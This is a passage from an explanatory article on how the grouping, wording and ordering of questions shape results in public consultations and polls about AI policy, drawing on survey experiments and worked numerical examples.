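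In a later experiment, people responded similarly when the researchers gave them a point of reference. All 475 participants first saw how much wealth the richer and poorer halves of the country hold. They then gave the richer half 66% when it was split into two groups and 73% when it was split into five. The effect was smaller than in the first experiment, and the change in grouping was also smaller.

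Bogard and colleagues found a partial remedy for people judging an existing distribution. When participants saw each group's share of total wealth, their ratings of fairness depended on how the researchers had divided the population. When they saw the average wealth per percentile, which corrects for group size, the division made no significant difference. The metric also affected support for redistribution, which was 56% among people who saw totals and more than 70% among those who saw averages.

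It is hard to see how an AI consultation could use this remedy. A designer can measure slices of a population, and so make them equal or adjust for differences in size, but privacy and misinformation have no comparable unit. Counting the people affected might work for some issues, but that would build in a view about what matters, and it would be very hard to do for a risk that may never materialise.

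### A simple model of the pull

A short formula shows which way a regrouping should push the result. Suppose a participant's answer is an average of an equal share and the share the participant would give without any influence from the categories. For an issue that fills one category,

share = a/k + (1 − a)w,

where k is the number of categories, w is the underlying weight the participant puts on the issue, and a is the strength of the pull, from 0 for someone who ignores the categories to 1 for someone who always splits equally. If the issue fills m categories, the first part becomes m × a/k and the second stays the same.

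In a hypothetical example, a government asks people to divide an AI safety budget among jobs, privacy, misinformation and catastrophic risk. The average participant thinks catastrophic risk should get 20% and has a pull of 0.5 toward an even split. Under the formula, catastrophic risk gets 0.5/4 + 0.5 × 20%, or 22.5%. If the designer replaces it with engineered pandemics, cyberattacks and loss of control, there are six categories, and those three together get 3 × 0.5/6 + 0.5 × 20%, or 35%. With a budget of $10 million, the regrouping gives these risks another $1.25 million even though participants' views haven't changed.

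An organiser could also get that result without changing the catastrophic risk category. Merging the other three issues into "everyday harms" would leave two categories, and catastrophic risk would again get 35% (0.5/2 + 0.5 × 20%). Anyone checking a draft for bias should therefore look at how finely it divides the rival issues as well as the disputed one.

Comparing each result with an equal split doesn't remove the problem. If the underlying weight were 35%, catastrophic risk would get 30% as one of four categories, more than its equal share of 25%. If it were split into three of six categories, it would get 42.5% in total, less than its equal share of 50%. A report could describe it as a higher or lower priority than average, depending on which set of categories it used.

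The charity and aid experiments show that the model predicts the size of an effect poorly. When the local funds go under one heading, the international charity's equal share rises by 30 points, from 20% to 50%, but its actual share rose by 34 points. The model can match this only if a is 34/30, or about 1.13, which would give people's own preferences a negative weight. The original experiment was imprecise, so chance may explain the mismatch.

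Chance is less likely to explain the model's poor fit to the aid data. In Xing and colleagues' first experiment, the equal share for families on $75,000 or less fell by 66.7 points between the two versions, from five-sixths to one-sixth, and their actual share fell by 45.3 points, so a is about 0.68. But these families got 49.4% as a single bracket, and for the model to produce that figure, w would have to be about 119%, more than the whole budget. The model assumes that participants start with a fixed weight for each issue, while the people in this experiment seem to have based their weights partly on the list in front of them. A designer who ran two versions of a consultation should report both results rather than use the formula to calculate a "corrected" one.

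### Splitting, nesting and the "other" category

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose between options by scoring them on several attributes, call a closely related problem splitting bias. As *Nudge for Deliberativeness* (2020) summarises it, people tend to give more weight to attributes they see as separate categories than to attributes grouped under one heading.

Splitting a category can reverse a decision even if nobody is dividing up money. Suppose a school board asks parents how much weight to give to cost, learning and safety when it buys an AI tutor, and the parents weight all three equally. Tutor A scores 9, 7 and 4 out of 10, and Tutor B scores 5, 6 and 8, so A wins with an average of 6.7 against 6.3. Now suppose the board splits safety into privacy, accuracy and overuse, and each tutor scores the same on all three as it did on safety. If parents again weight every category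 equally, B wins by 7.0 to 5.6. Real parents wouldn't all choose equal weights, but leaning that way would be enough to change a close decision.

Nesting issues under headings has the opposite effect, because issues under one heading tend to share a single portion. Headings can also make a long list easier to use, and a flat list isn't neutral just because it has none. A designer who can't choose between the two formats can give each one to a randomly selected group and report both results, as with open and closed questions.

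An "other" category is an extreme kind of nesting, since it puts everything the designer left out under one vague heading. The "more than $75,000" bracket worked similarly in the aid experiment. Participants gave the families in it 5.3% of the money when they were in a single bracket, but 50.6% when the form divided them into five. However, higher incomes are a poor stand-in for unlisted AI risks, and participants had a reason to put richer families last.

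In a budget, participants may also give some money to "other" just because it is on the form. In the invented example, adding it as a fifth category would make the formula cut the share for catastrophic risk from 22.5% to 20%, even if participants had no other issue in mind. Money in "other" is therefore weak evidence that people want to fund something in particular, and a form should have a space for them to say what the money is for. When people have to name only one issue from a list, however, they probably choose "other" too rarely, since Pew found in 2008 that few people go outside the issues offered.

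The pull towards equal shares is weaker in formats without a fixed total, such as statement voting. But splitting an issue into three statements still gives it three chances to appear among the most popular statements, and a company that counts those by category will make the issue look more important. Grouping can also affect single choices. Xing and colleagues cite a study in which primary care providers chose aggressive treatments less often when the form grouped those treatments than when it listed them individually.

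### A budget with four fixed priorities

*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago, used this kind of budget for AI policy. It tested whether an AI agent can represent a person in a policy discussion. The researchers first had agents draft rules on behalf of simulated people, who were happy with almost any draft. The researchers then switched to budgets because a fixed total forces participants to give something up.

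In the main experiment with humans, 746 Americans each went through three procedures in random order. In one, the participant discussed a budget directly with four AI agents. In another, an agent interviewed the participant and then joined the discussion on the participant's behalf. In the third, a single AI model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget alone. Each procedure dealt with a different topic, drawn at random from six, and each topic had four fixed priorities. The priorities for privacy were consent for the use of personal data, limits on government surveillance, collecting as little data as possible, and personal ownership of data. Participants were most satisfied with the direct discussion, which they rated 7.6 out of 10, compared with 6.9 for the agent and 6.1 for the single model.

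Fixed priorities were reasonable because the researchers wanted to compare procedures. All three procedures used the same lists, so the lists can't explain why people preferred one to another. But Anthis and colleagues chose the wording of the priorities partly so that simulated people would divide the money roughly evenly among them. Near-equal average budgets would therefore be weak evidence that the public cares equally about the four priorities.

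The way a list divides an issue into priorities could change how much money each part of the issue gets. On AI and the economy, one of the four priorities is growth, which covers productivity, jobs and business opportunities. The others are laws that protect human work, higher taxes on AI companies, and a universal basic income. A participant who splits the money equally gives growth 25%. If productivity, jobs and business opportunities were separate priorities, an equal split would give them 50% in total. In cybersecurity, two of the four priorities are securing computer systems with AI and giving people better AI tools to protect themselves. A designer could easily merge these into one, and an equal split would then give them a third of the money instead of half.

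Anthis and colleagues could have tested this by giving a random half of the participants a regrouped list. If the pull were 0.5, as in the invented example, splitting growth into three would raise its share by 12.5 points. For comparison, the direct discussion changed participants' own budgets by 15.4 points on average. It would be useful to know whether regrouping the list can change a budget nearly as much as a discussion does, and whether people who have argued about the priorities become less sensitive to how the designer divided them.

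Regrouping the list would also have affected how much agreement the researchers measured. They scored the similarity of two budgets as 100 minus half the sum of the differences between them in each category. Suppose one person allocates 40% to consent and 20% to each of the other privacy priorities, while the group's budget has 40% for collecting less data and 20% for each of the rest. Two categories differ by 20 points each, so the similarity is 80. If the form had combined consent and data collection under one heading, both budgets would have 60% there, and the similarity would be 100. Merging categories cannot lower this score, so measured agreement will tend to be higher in a consultation with broad headings than in one with narrow headings.

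None of the experiments described here regrouped the issues in an AI consultation and compared the results. The experiments on aid and wealth give strong reason to expect that grouping will affect the results of a budget exercise, but a designer can't use them to predict how large the effect will be.

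## Wording the labels, definitions and statements

After grouping the issues, a designer has to label each one, write a statement for people to judge, and decide whether to define terms such as "AI". Equivalence framing changes the wording but keeps the meaning, as when "nine in ten alerts are justified" becomes "one in ten is a false alarm". Emphasis framing stresses a different side of the issue or gives a different reason for a view.

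Only equivalence framing, which compares two wordings of the same question, can clearly show inconsistency, because a person who would say yes to one and no to the other has contradicted themselves. When the wordings differ in emphasis, a person's answer may change because they thought of something relevant.

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Donald Rugg published the classic equivalence experiment in 1941. He asked one group of Americans whether the United States should "allow" public speeches against democracy, and another whether it should "forbid" them. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports that 75% would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Later studies confirmed the gap, including Schuman and Presser's experiments in the 1970s, which CBS News describes. Rugg thought "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends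 How You Ask*.

Hans Hippler and Norbert Schwarz proposed a different explanation in *Not forbidding isn't allowing*, based on four experiments with 1,008 German adults. They argued that people who don't care either way say no to both questions. If that accounts for Rugg's whole gap, 54% of Americans opposed the speeches, 25% wanted to allow them, and 21% were indifferent. A report would count the indifferent people as opponents of the speeches if it used the "allow" question, and as defenders if it used the "forbid" question.

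This explanation also makes the answers less clearly inconsistent. Someone who answers no to "Should the United States allow this?" may mean only that the country has no duty to allow it, which doesn't commit them to supporting a ban. Exactly equivalent wordings are rarer than they seem, and the safest examples are arithmetical, like the false alarms. An AI consultation that asks whether the government should "allow" or "forbid" companion chatbots for children would have the same problem as Rugg's questions. Adding "I don't mind either way" as an answer would at least show how many people are indifferent.

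The verb may also affect how people respond to arguments. *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* reports three experiments in which 655 people read arguments for and against genetically modified organisms, euthanasia or barbecues in public places. People asked to consider forbidding these things moved further from their initial view than people asked to consider allowing them. In the last experiment, the people considering a ban also judged the arguments on the two sides more evenly. A consultation that gives people arguments to read could therefore change more minds just by asking whether to forbid something instead of whether to allow it.

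### When the emphasis changes

In a 1997 experiment on emphasis, Thomas Nelson, Rosalee Clawson and Zoe Oxley showed people one of two news reports about a Ku Klux Klan rally. People were more tolerant of the rally when the report focused on free speech than when it focused on public order. The two responses are consistent, because someone can care about both and give more weight to whichever the report brought to mind.

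YouGov, a polling company, measured a similar effect by randomly assigning people to one of three versions of a question about whether the United Kingdom should leave the European Convention on Human Rights.

| Version | Leave | Stay |
|---|---|---|
| Agree or disagree: leave, to control who enters the country better | 38% | 41% |
| Agree or disagree: remain, so that everyone's rights have legal protection | 21% | 61% |
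| Should the UK withdraw or stay? | 20% | 48% |

Most of the change in answers came from people without a firm view. In the neutral version, 32% took neither side, compared with 21% when the statement gave a reason to leave and 18% when it gave a reason to stay. YouGov picked the subject because few people have strong opinions on it.

Some rewordings change the proposal itself. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) describes an experiment in which AI researchers imagined that they worked at a company and had come to believe its largest model has subjective experience. About 54% supported the proposed project when the question didn't mention safeguards, and 22% did when it said there were none. The two groups were judging different projects, so the 32-point gap is not good evidence that experts are easy to sway.

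### Agreement bias

Unlike the neutral question, the two loaded statements in the table also ask people to agree or disagree. Some people tend to agree with a statement regardless of its content, especially if they know little about the subject. This is agreement bias, which survey researchers call acquiescence.

YouGov tested agreement bias separately by asking whether the British government was doing enough to help Ukraine. When people were asked whether they agreed that it was "not doing enough", 22% agreed, and 24% agreed when the question said "agree or disagree". When they were asked whether it was doing too little, too much or about the right amount, 17% chose "too little". The difference of 5 to 7 points may not all be agreement bias, since only the last version offered "about the right amount" as an answer. But it is much smaller than the 18 points by which the loaded statement raised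 support for leaving the convention, so the reason in that statement probably mattered more than the format.

A list of statements that begin "The AI should..." is especially likely to produce agreement bias. Each statement sounds sensible and leaves out the drawbacks of what it proposes. Participants vote quickly, and if every statement proposes a rule, they can get through the list by agreeing each time. In the chatbot consultation invented earlier, a participant could agree both that the chatbot should alert the emergency services when a user is in danger and that it should never pass on what a user has said. The company would record strong support for two rules that it can't follow at the same time.

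A company may also learn very little from high agreement. In *Preliminary survey results*, Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues (2023) found overwhelming agreement in the United States and Europe that AI requires careful management. They concluded that developers and policymakers still needed to work out what kind of management would satisfy the public. People who want a licensing system and people who want companies to test their own products can both agree with that statement about careful management.

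### Reversed and paired statements

A designer can expose agreement bias by giving a random half of the participants the opposite statement. Suppose that 10% of people agree with anything, and that of the rest, 60% favour emergency alerts and 40% oppose them. If there is no neutral answer, the results would be:

- "The chatbot should alert the emergency services": 0.9 × 60% + 10% = 64% agree.
- "The chatbot should not alert the emergency services": 0.9 × 40% + 10% = 46% agree.

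The two agreement figures add up to 110%, and the extra 10 points come from the people who agree with anything. Averaging the 64% who agree with the first statement and the 54% who disagree with the second gives 59%, close to the 60% among people who responded to the content. The calculation assumes that the two statements are exact opposites, but the research on "forbid" and "allow" suggests that adding "not" may do more than reverse the meaning.

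Reversed statements can also be hard to read. *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), by the FrameWorks Institute, which studies how to communicate about social issues, includes the reversed items from the institute's American surveys. One is "Algorithms can't be biased". Another is "I don't believe that companies will reduce bias in their AI technologies", which people have to disagree with if they think companies will reduce bias. People who lose track of the negatives will give the opposite of the answer they intend, and an analyst could mistake this confusion for agreement bias.

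A reversed item can also mislead if its wording is too strong. Someone who thinks AI is usually fair should still disagree with FrameWorks' item that the results of AI "always lead to fair outcomes", and FrameWorks would then count that person as seeing bias in AI. But leaving out reversed items is risky too. FrameWorks used another set of eight statements, all misconceptions, including that AI can feel emotions and that it doesn't need human input. A well-informed person was supposed to reject all eight, so a participant who agreed with everything would have looked badly misinformed.

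Another solution is to put two opposing statements side by side and ask which comes closer to the participant's view, as Research!America (2026) did in a survey on whether AI is more of a risk or a benefit. Participants can't answer a pair by simply agreeing. But they have twice as much to read, and they may agree with both statements or neither. The designer must also decide which view to present as the opposite. "The chatbot should protect privacy" could be paired with a statement about safety, convenience or the company's costs, and each pairing could produce a different result.

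For most consultations, a question that names the alternatives is probably clearer than either solution. "When a user seems to be in danger, should the chatbot alert the emergency services, suggest that the user call them, or do neither?" has no confusing negatives and gives the company an answer it can use.

### What people picture when they read "AI"

Two American polls from 2025 seem to contradict each other. In a survey by the polling company Ipsos, 42% thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% thought the reverse. In Pew's survey, 50% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited. *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, by the research firm Second Raven, argues that people were thinking about different things when they answered. The firm put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults and had an AI interviewer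 ask what they had in mind.

Most people thought of tools such as ChatGPT, but others pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Only 36% considered effects on society, such as lost jobs or surveillance. In this group, 31% said the benefits were greater and 39% disagreed. Among those who mentioned only effects on individuals, 62% said the benefits were greater and 10% disagreed.

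Second Raven overstates its finding when it says that what people were thinking about entirely determined the outcome. It didn't randomly assign participants to think about society, so people who already disliked AI may have been more likely to bring up its social harms. Participants also gave their reasons after answering, so they may have looked for reasons that justified their answer. Second Raven's result was 50% to 20%, far from the near tie that Ipsos found with the same question, so something besides the wording must affect the figures.

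The two original questions bring different things to mind, but they also differ in form. Ipsos used a statement, which invites agreement, while Pew asked about feelings and offered the option "equally concerned and excited", which 38% chose. Given these differences, nobody should treat the two results as measurements of the same opinion, but comparing them can't show which difference mattered most.

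Defining AI at the start can help people answer with the same meaning in mind, but it can also influence their answers. FrameWorks tested five definitions on 250 people, whose own descriptions of AI had ranged from mathematical algorithms to a sentient, autonomous entity. Each person read one definition, and 21% said it changed their understanding. One of the two most effective definitions said that AI finds patterns in data but "does not have awareness or consciousness like humans do". Participants then rated statements such as "AI can develop a consciousness", so those given this definition had practically read the answer already. In a consultation on the moral status of AI systems, the same definition would settle part of the question in advance.

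A definition may matter less for a broad question. In November 2021, Pew introduced its question with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs". By December 2022, it had switched to the current wording. According to Pew Research Center (2026), the share who were more concerned than excited rose only from 37% to 38% between those surveys. This wasn't an experiment, so a real change in opinion could have hidden an effect of the definition. The share then rose to 52% by August 2023, after ChatGPT's release. Wording can't explain that rise, because it hadn't changed.

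Technical labels are a simpler problem. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Pew researcher Eileen Yam said Pew wouldn't use the term "algorithmic bias" with the general public. Pew often offers "Not sure" as an answer, and around a fifth of people choose it on some questions about AI. If a consultation left that option out, those people would have to skip the question or guess, and some would probably just agree with the statement.

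The breadth of a label can also affect how people respond to it. In an April 2023 poll, YouGov asked 1,000 Americans how concerned they were about the end of the human race, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. It then asked about particular causes, and 66% were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity. At least 23% were therefore concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity but had not said they were concerned about humanity ending. A consultation that lists "catastrophic risk" may get lower ratings than one that lists "engineered pandemics", even from people who understand both terms.

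### Experiments on wording about AI

The same YouGov poll included a split-ballot experiment about an open letter, signed by technology leaders weeks earlier, that called for a six-month pause in some AI development. Support for a pause was 57% in the group that got a plain question, 61% in the group that also read about the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", and 60% in the group that read both the warning and the critics' reply that AI could bring enormous benefits.

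YouGov fairly concluded that wording seemed to have little effect, but the experiment could have missed a modest one. Each group had about 333 people, so the margin of error on a difference is around 7 points. The second wording came from a larger poll earlier that month, in which 69% supported a pause. Support fell 8 points between the two polls, more than it differed between any of the three wordings. The fall may have come from the time between the polls, the earlier questions or the slightly different sample.

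Some critics worry that human-like language makes people overestimate AI. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with 718 of their 815 American participants, who answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages of articles. Some read that nobody understands how large models "think and make the decisions they do". Others read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". A similar pair of texts described recommendation systems.

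Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which measure how many times more probable the data are under one hypothesis than under another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that there is no effect. When they combined the results for the two technologies, the data favoured no effect on 12 of 13 outcomes, including fear of losing control of AI and who should take responsibility for harm. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. Hou and colleagues note that small effects could still exist, or build up over years of reading such language. But wording such as "the chatbot decides" is probably a minor concern in a half-hour consultation.

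The other 97 participants read articles warning of catastrophic dangers from AI. Afterwards they were more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (a factor of 37). Their views on how responsible users and developers are for harm from AI showed little sign of change. The result on losing control was inconclusive, which is surprising given the dangers the articles described.

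This part of the study is weaker than the comparison of human-like and plain language, because it has no control group and relies on changes between the two surveys. The questions about safety testing also differed before and after the reading, which could explain some of the lost confidence. The language comparison doesn't have that problem, because both groups answered the same questions in each survey.

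Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to read a positive text about AI and the environment, a negative one, or, as a control, no text. The positive text said that AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the negative text said that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland. Participants then answered on scales from −100 to 100.

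| Outcome | Control average | Effect of positive text | Effect of negative text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI will help the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for stricter environmental rules for AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 (not significant) | +5.4 |

The negative text changed people's beliefs about the environment roughly five times as much as it changed their support for regulation. It also lowered their view of AI's effect on humanity by 10.5 points, so a description attached to one item could affect answers to others. Whether the text cited a scientist or a news article made almost no difference.

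The texts contained different facts about different technologies, although Brodeur and colleagues call this framing. Someone who learns that AI could use as much power as Ireland has a reason to think worse of it. The positive text raised support for subsidies for AI-enabled heating and cooling by 15.4 points, probably because it was mainly about energy use in buildings. These findings, Hou and colleagues' results and the headlines that Hoes and Gilardi tested suggest that designers should worry more about which facts a description includes than about its style.

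### Level and direction in five American polls

Designers who can't agree on one wording can test whether any conclusion holds under every proposed wording. Negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five American surveys that Roser compared, but the percentages varied widely. The table compares three of these surveys, using figures from Roser and the Annenberg Public Policy Center. The last column leaves out everyone who chose a middle answer or had no opinion.

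| Survey | Subject | Positive | Middle | Negative | Negative share of those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Feelings about AI in daily life | 9% | 37% | 52% | 85% |
| Annenberg | AI's impact on the US over ten years | 18% | 35% | 39% | 68% |
| Quinnipiac | More good or more harm | 34% | – | 55% | 62% |

A middle answer lowers both the positive and negative percentages. Counting only the people who took a side doesn't fully correct for this, since the last column still runs from 62% to 85%. Concern outnumbers excitement on both Pew's question and Quinnipiac's, but the ratio is more than five to one only on Pew's.

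The direction in which opinion leans is therefore a better basis for a decision than the exact percentage. A government could reasonably conclude from these surveys that more Americans expect harm from AI than expect good, but not that a majority expect harm. Annenberg found that 39% did, and the figure in the Gallup survey that Roser includes was nearly four in ten, according to Semafor. If a government decided to act only when more than half of the public was worried, whether it acted would depend on which question it asked.

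Even the shared direction doesn't hold for every question, despite the phrase "no matter how you ask" in Roser's title. The 2025 Ipsos question about products and services produced a near tie, and Second Raven's repeat of it came out clearly positive. All five of Roser's surveys asked about AI more generally, so the shared direction may not extend to the particular products people use. It doesn't extend to other countries either. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries that Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones.

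Roser also left out polls of volunteers who sign up online, because these can give very biased results. In one such poll, a fifth of the American respondents under 30 endorsed the claim that the Holocaust never happened, but only 3% of that age group did so when Pew put the same question to a randomly recruited panel. Many consultations rely on volunteers, and careful wording won't make their percentages representative.

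### How large framing effects usually are

There are few experiments on AI, but political scientists have run many on other subjects. *Real, but Limited* (Amsalem and Zoizner, 2020) combined 138 experiments on political framing and found medium-sized effects on attitudes and emotions and negligible effects on behaviour. The effects were also small in more realistic studies where people met competing frames, as they do when both sides of a debate make their case.

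The weak effect of framing on behaviour shouldn't reassure a designer, because a consultation collects attitudes. The finding on competing frames is more useful, because most lists of statements present one side of an issue in each item without a reply, and framing tends to work best under those conditions. YouGov's loaded statement about the human rights convention was one such item. YouGov's third question about an AI pause gave both the warning and the critics' reply, and support was within 3 points of the result for the plain version. However, the one-sided wording was only 4 points from the plain version, so the experiment can't show that the reply reduced the effect of framing.

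A designer could apply the finding by adding the best reason on each side to a disputed item. For the emergency alerts, the designer might write that an alert could save a life and that a false alarm could bring the police to someone's door. The added reasons make the item longer, and the designer has to choose them fairly. If one is vivid and the other dull, the item may look balanced and still favour one side. Schuman's solution for the survey on animal experiments, having an opponent of the sponsor help write the questions, would work here too. Discussion can also bring in competing frames if the participants disagree.

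## Ordering the questions

A designer who has settled the wording still has to order the questions, the possible answers to each question, and the blocks of questions on the same topic.

Answer order often has only a small effect. According to Pew Research Center, people surveyed by telephone tend to pick answers they heard late in the list, while people who read the list themselves tend to pick from the top. Kalton and Schuman describe the tendency as slight for written lists and report mixed evidence for spoken ones. In experiments with four simple questions, the answer interviewers read out first gained about 2%.

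Long lists are more of a concern. In a British experiment on what people read, weekly publications got only three-quarters as much readership when they were at the end of the list as when they were at the start, perhaps because people tired of the task. A consultation that asks people to tick which of 40 AI risks worry them could understate concern about the last few in the same way.

One block of questions can also affect answers to another. In the American National Crime Survey, interviewers asked a random half of adults many questions about neighbourhood safety and the police before asking whether they had been victims of crime. This half reported about 20% more personal crimes and 13% more property crimes than the other half. The organisers had put the attitude questions first because they worried that the crime questions would influence the attitude answers. Analysts concluded that the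 extra questions had mostly improved the reporting, so an order that changes answers more isn't always worse.

### How an earlier question affects a later one

The crime questions probably worked by bringing things to mind, which is the second of the four steps in answering a question. An earlier question can also make people feel they should answer consistently, or give them something to compare the next question with.

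In a 1948 experiment, support for admitting Communist reporters rose from 37% to 73% when people were first asked about American reporters in Russia. The usual explanation is that people want to be consistent. Stark, Silber and colleagues (2018), in *Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures*, attribute the change to a norm of evenhandedness, the idea that rivals deserve the same treatment. They expect the effect only among people who accept the norm, prefer one of the rivals, and don't think of fairness until the second question.

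A 1947 experiment shows how question order can affect a comparison. Americans said whether labour unions and businesses should be allowed to give money to political campaigns.

| Who may contribute | Yes, when this question came first | Yes, when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | 23% | 16% |
| Businesses | 14% | 24% |

Unions were 9 points ahead on the first question and 8 points behind on the second. A consultation sets up the same situation if it asks whether a chatbot may write speeches for one political party and then asks about the rival party.

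The effect seems to be weaker now. Stark and colleagues repeated the experiment between 2013 and 2015. In the United States, Canada, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, where people still preferred unions, asking about business contributions second raised support for them by only 4 to 6 points. Other researchers reran the reporters experiment in 36 samples, usually with North Korea or another country in place of the communist countries. *Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that the effect was significant in only 36% of the samples but clear in the combined data. The results varied across samples no more than would be expected by chance, so many of the non-significant results may have come from testing too few people.

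Comparison is harder to explain. In 1979, 61% of Americans said abortion should be legal for a married woman who wants no more children, but only 48% did when they had first answered a question about a serious defect in the baby. Wanting no more children may have seemed a weak reason beside a birth defect. Or people may have assumed that the new question excluded birth defects, since they had just answered a question about those. Stark and colleagues found the effect again in most of the countries they studied, including Denmark, Norway and Sweden. Neither explanation fits those three countries well, because people there accepted both reasons about equally.

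Answers to a general question can also change when a specific one comes before it. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which 34% of people said driving standards had fallen when they were asked this first, but 27% said so when they were first asked about young drivers. Some people may have left young drivers out of their general judgement because they had already complained about them. The difference appeared only among people aged 45 or over, for whom it was 12 percentage points.

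Pew found a shift in the opposite direction in December 2008. Overall, 78% of Americans were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% when they had just rated President George W. Bush. Thinking about the president seems to have worsened their view of the country, while thinking about young drivers improved people's view of everyone else. A designer therefore can't predict which way answers will move just from knowing that a specific question comes before a general one.

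Sometimes the order of questions doesn't change people's answers. Höhne and Goerres (2023), in *Question order effects*, asked 874 people in a German online panel about political solidarity within Germany and within Europe, and found no sign that the order affected their answers. After many experiments of their own, Schuman and Presser concluded that order effects "can be very large" and "are difficult to predict" (quoted in Effortmark's *Book review*, 2011).

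### The "Yes, Prime Minister" test

The best-known demonstration of question-order effects comes from the BBC comedy *Yes, Prime Minister*. The civil servant Sir Humphrey Appleby asks a colleague two series of questions, leading him first to support and then to oppose the return of compulsory national service. Ipsos, in *Yes, Prime Minister* (2024), put each series to a separate sample of 1,079 British adults.

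Ipsos asked the first sample about youth unemployment, teenage crime, discipline in schools, and whether young people would welcome authority and leadership. It then asked whether respondents would be in favour of reintroducing national service. Ipsos asked the second sample about the danger of war, the growth of armaments, and the danger of giving young people guns and teaching them to kill. Finally, it asked whether they would oppose reintroducing national service.

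| Final question | Yes | No | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would you be in favour? | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Would you oppose it? | 48% | 34% | 17% |

More people supported national service than opposed it in the first sample, but more opposed it in the second. Support was 11 points lower in the second sample, well beyond the margin of error of about 4 points.

But the experiment changed both the earlier questions and the verb in the last one. Agreement bias could account for the whole result, even if the earlier questions had no effect. Suppose that 35% of people support national service, 38% oppose it, 17% don't know, and the other 10% say yes to whatever the interviewer asks. The first version, which asked whether people would support it, would then get 45% yes and 38% no. The second, which asked whether they would oppose it, would get 48% yes and 35% no. These figures are almost exactly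 what Ipsos found.

The earlier questions may have had only a modest effect, because Sir Humphrey's method depends on people answering yes to one question after another, and many did not. Only 52% said they were worried about young people without jobs, and 59% thought young people would welcome authority. To separate the effect of the earlier questions from that of the last question's wording, Ipsos would have needed to ask each version of the last question after each series, and to ask another group the last question with nothing before it.

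The test wasn't meant as serious polling. In *Yes Prime Minister, questionnaire design matters*, Ipsos says it would never normally ask about such a topic in this way. It adds that the British Polling Council requires its members to publish all the relevant questions in the order they asked them. AI consultations could easily follow the same rule, but many publish their results by theme, so readers can't see what participants had just been thinking about.

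### Facts before party positions

The order of information can matter as well as the order of questions. In *Preempting polarization*, Kashner and Stalinski (2024) recruited 851 Republicans for an online study of net neutrality, the principle that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. All participants got two blocks of material, in random order. One contained videos with arguments for and against the policy, and participants then had to explain in at least 20 words which argument they found convincing. The other showed that Democrats supported net neutrality and Republicans opposed it.

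Each participant then received a 50-cent bonus to keep or share with a charity that campaigns for net neutrality. People who saw the arguments first gave 21.6% of it on average, compared with 14.7% among those who saw the party positions first. That is 46.9% more (p = 0.001), but the difference is about three and a half cents. A follow-up several weeks later, which disguised its link to the first study, still found a difference in support for net neutrality but none on two unrelated issues.

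When Kashner and Stalinski ran the same study with 841 Democrats, the order changed donations by only 1.5 percentage points, which was not significant (p = 0.585). The Democrats were learning that their own party agreed with the charity, so this was not strictly a failed replication. Many already supported the policy, so the party's position was less likely to change their minds, and some may have felt that the party would handle the issue without their money.

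The second study is also too imprecise to show that Democrats respond differently. Its p-value implies a margin of error of about 5 points either way, so the true effect among Democrats could be slightly negative or nearly as large as the 6.9 points among Republicans. Kashner and Stalinski registered their plan for the Republican study in advance, and the follow-up supports it, so it is decent evidence that order can matter for people who would otherwise follow their party on an unfamiliar issue. It doesn't show that putting the arguments first works for everyone. Participants also had to commit to a view in writing, so the order alone may not be enough.

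Many AI policies are still unfamiliar in this way. If a consultation has to mention that a party or a well-known company supports a proposal, it takes little effort to let people judge the proposal first.

### A regularity in pairs of yes-or-no questions

Order effects may be hard to predict, but they seem to follow one rule. *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments* (Wang, Solloway and colleagues, 2014) examined pairs of yes-or-no questions in 70 national surveys, each with 651 to 3,006 participants, and in two laboratory experiments. Changing the order can change how many people say yes to each question, but the total share who say yes to one and no to the other stays about the same.

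*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) illustrates the rule with a 1997 Gallup poll that asked whether Bill Clinton and Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Clinton got 50% yes answers when his name came first and 57% when it came second, while Gore got 68% when first and 60% when second. Among people who answered yes or no to both questions, 22.1% gave opposite answers in one order and 22.5% in the other.

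A hypothetical example shows how much answers can change even when the rule holds. Two groups of 100 people say whether a chatbot should be allowed to give medical advice and legal advice.

| Answers | Medical question first | Legal question first |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 40 | 50 |
| Yes to medical advice only | 10 | 16 |
| Yes to legal advice only | 20 | 14 |
| No to both | 30 | 20 |

The rule holds here because 30 people give opposite answers to the two questions in each order. Yet support for medical advice is 50% when that question comes first and 66% when it comes second. A designer therefore can't tell whether order matters from the fact that the rule holds.

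The rule comes from the mathematics of quantum physics, where the order of two measurements can affect their results. Wang and Busemeyer use this mathematics to describe judgements, representing a person's beliefs as an arrow. Answering a question projects the arrow onto a direction that stands for the answer, as a lamp casts a shadow onto a wall, and the person answers the next question from this new position. The order effect arises because changing the order of the projections generally changes the result.

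If A and B are the projections for "yes" to each question, the probability of opposite answers is

⟨A + B − AB − BA⟩,

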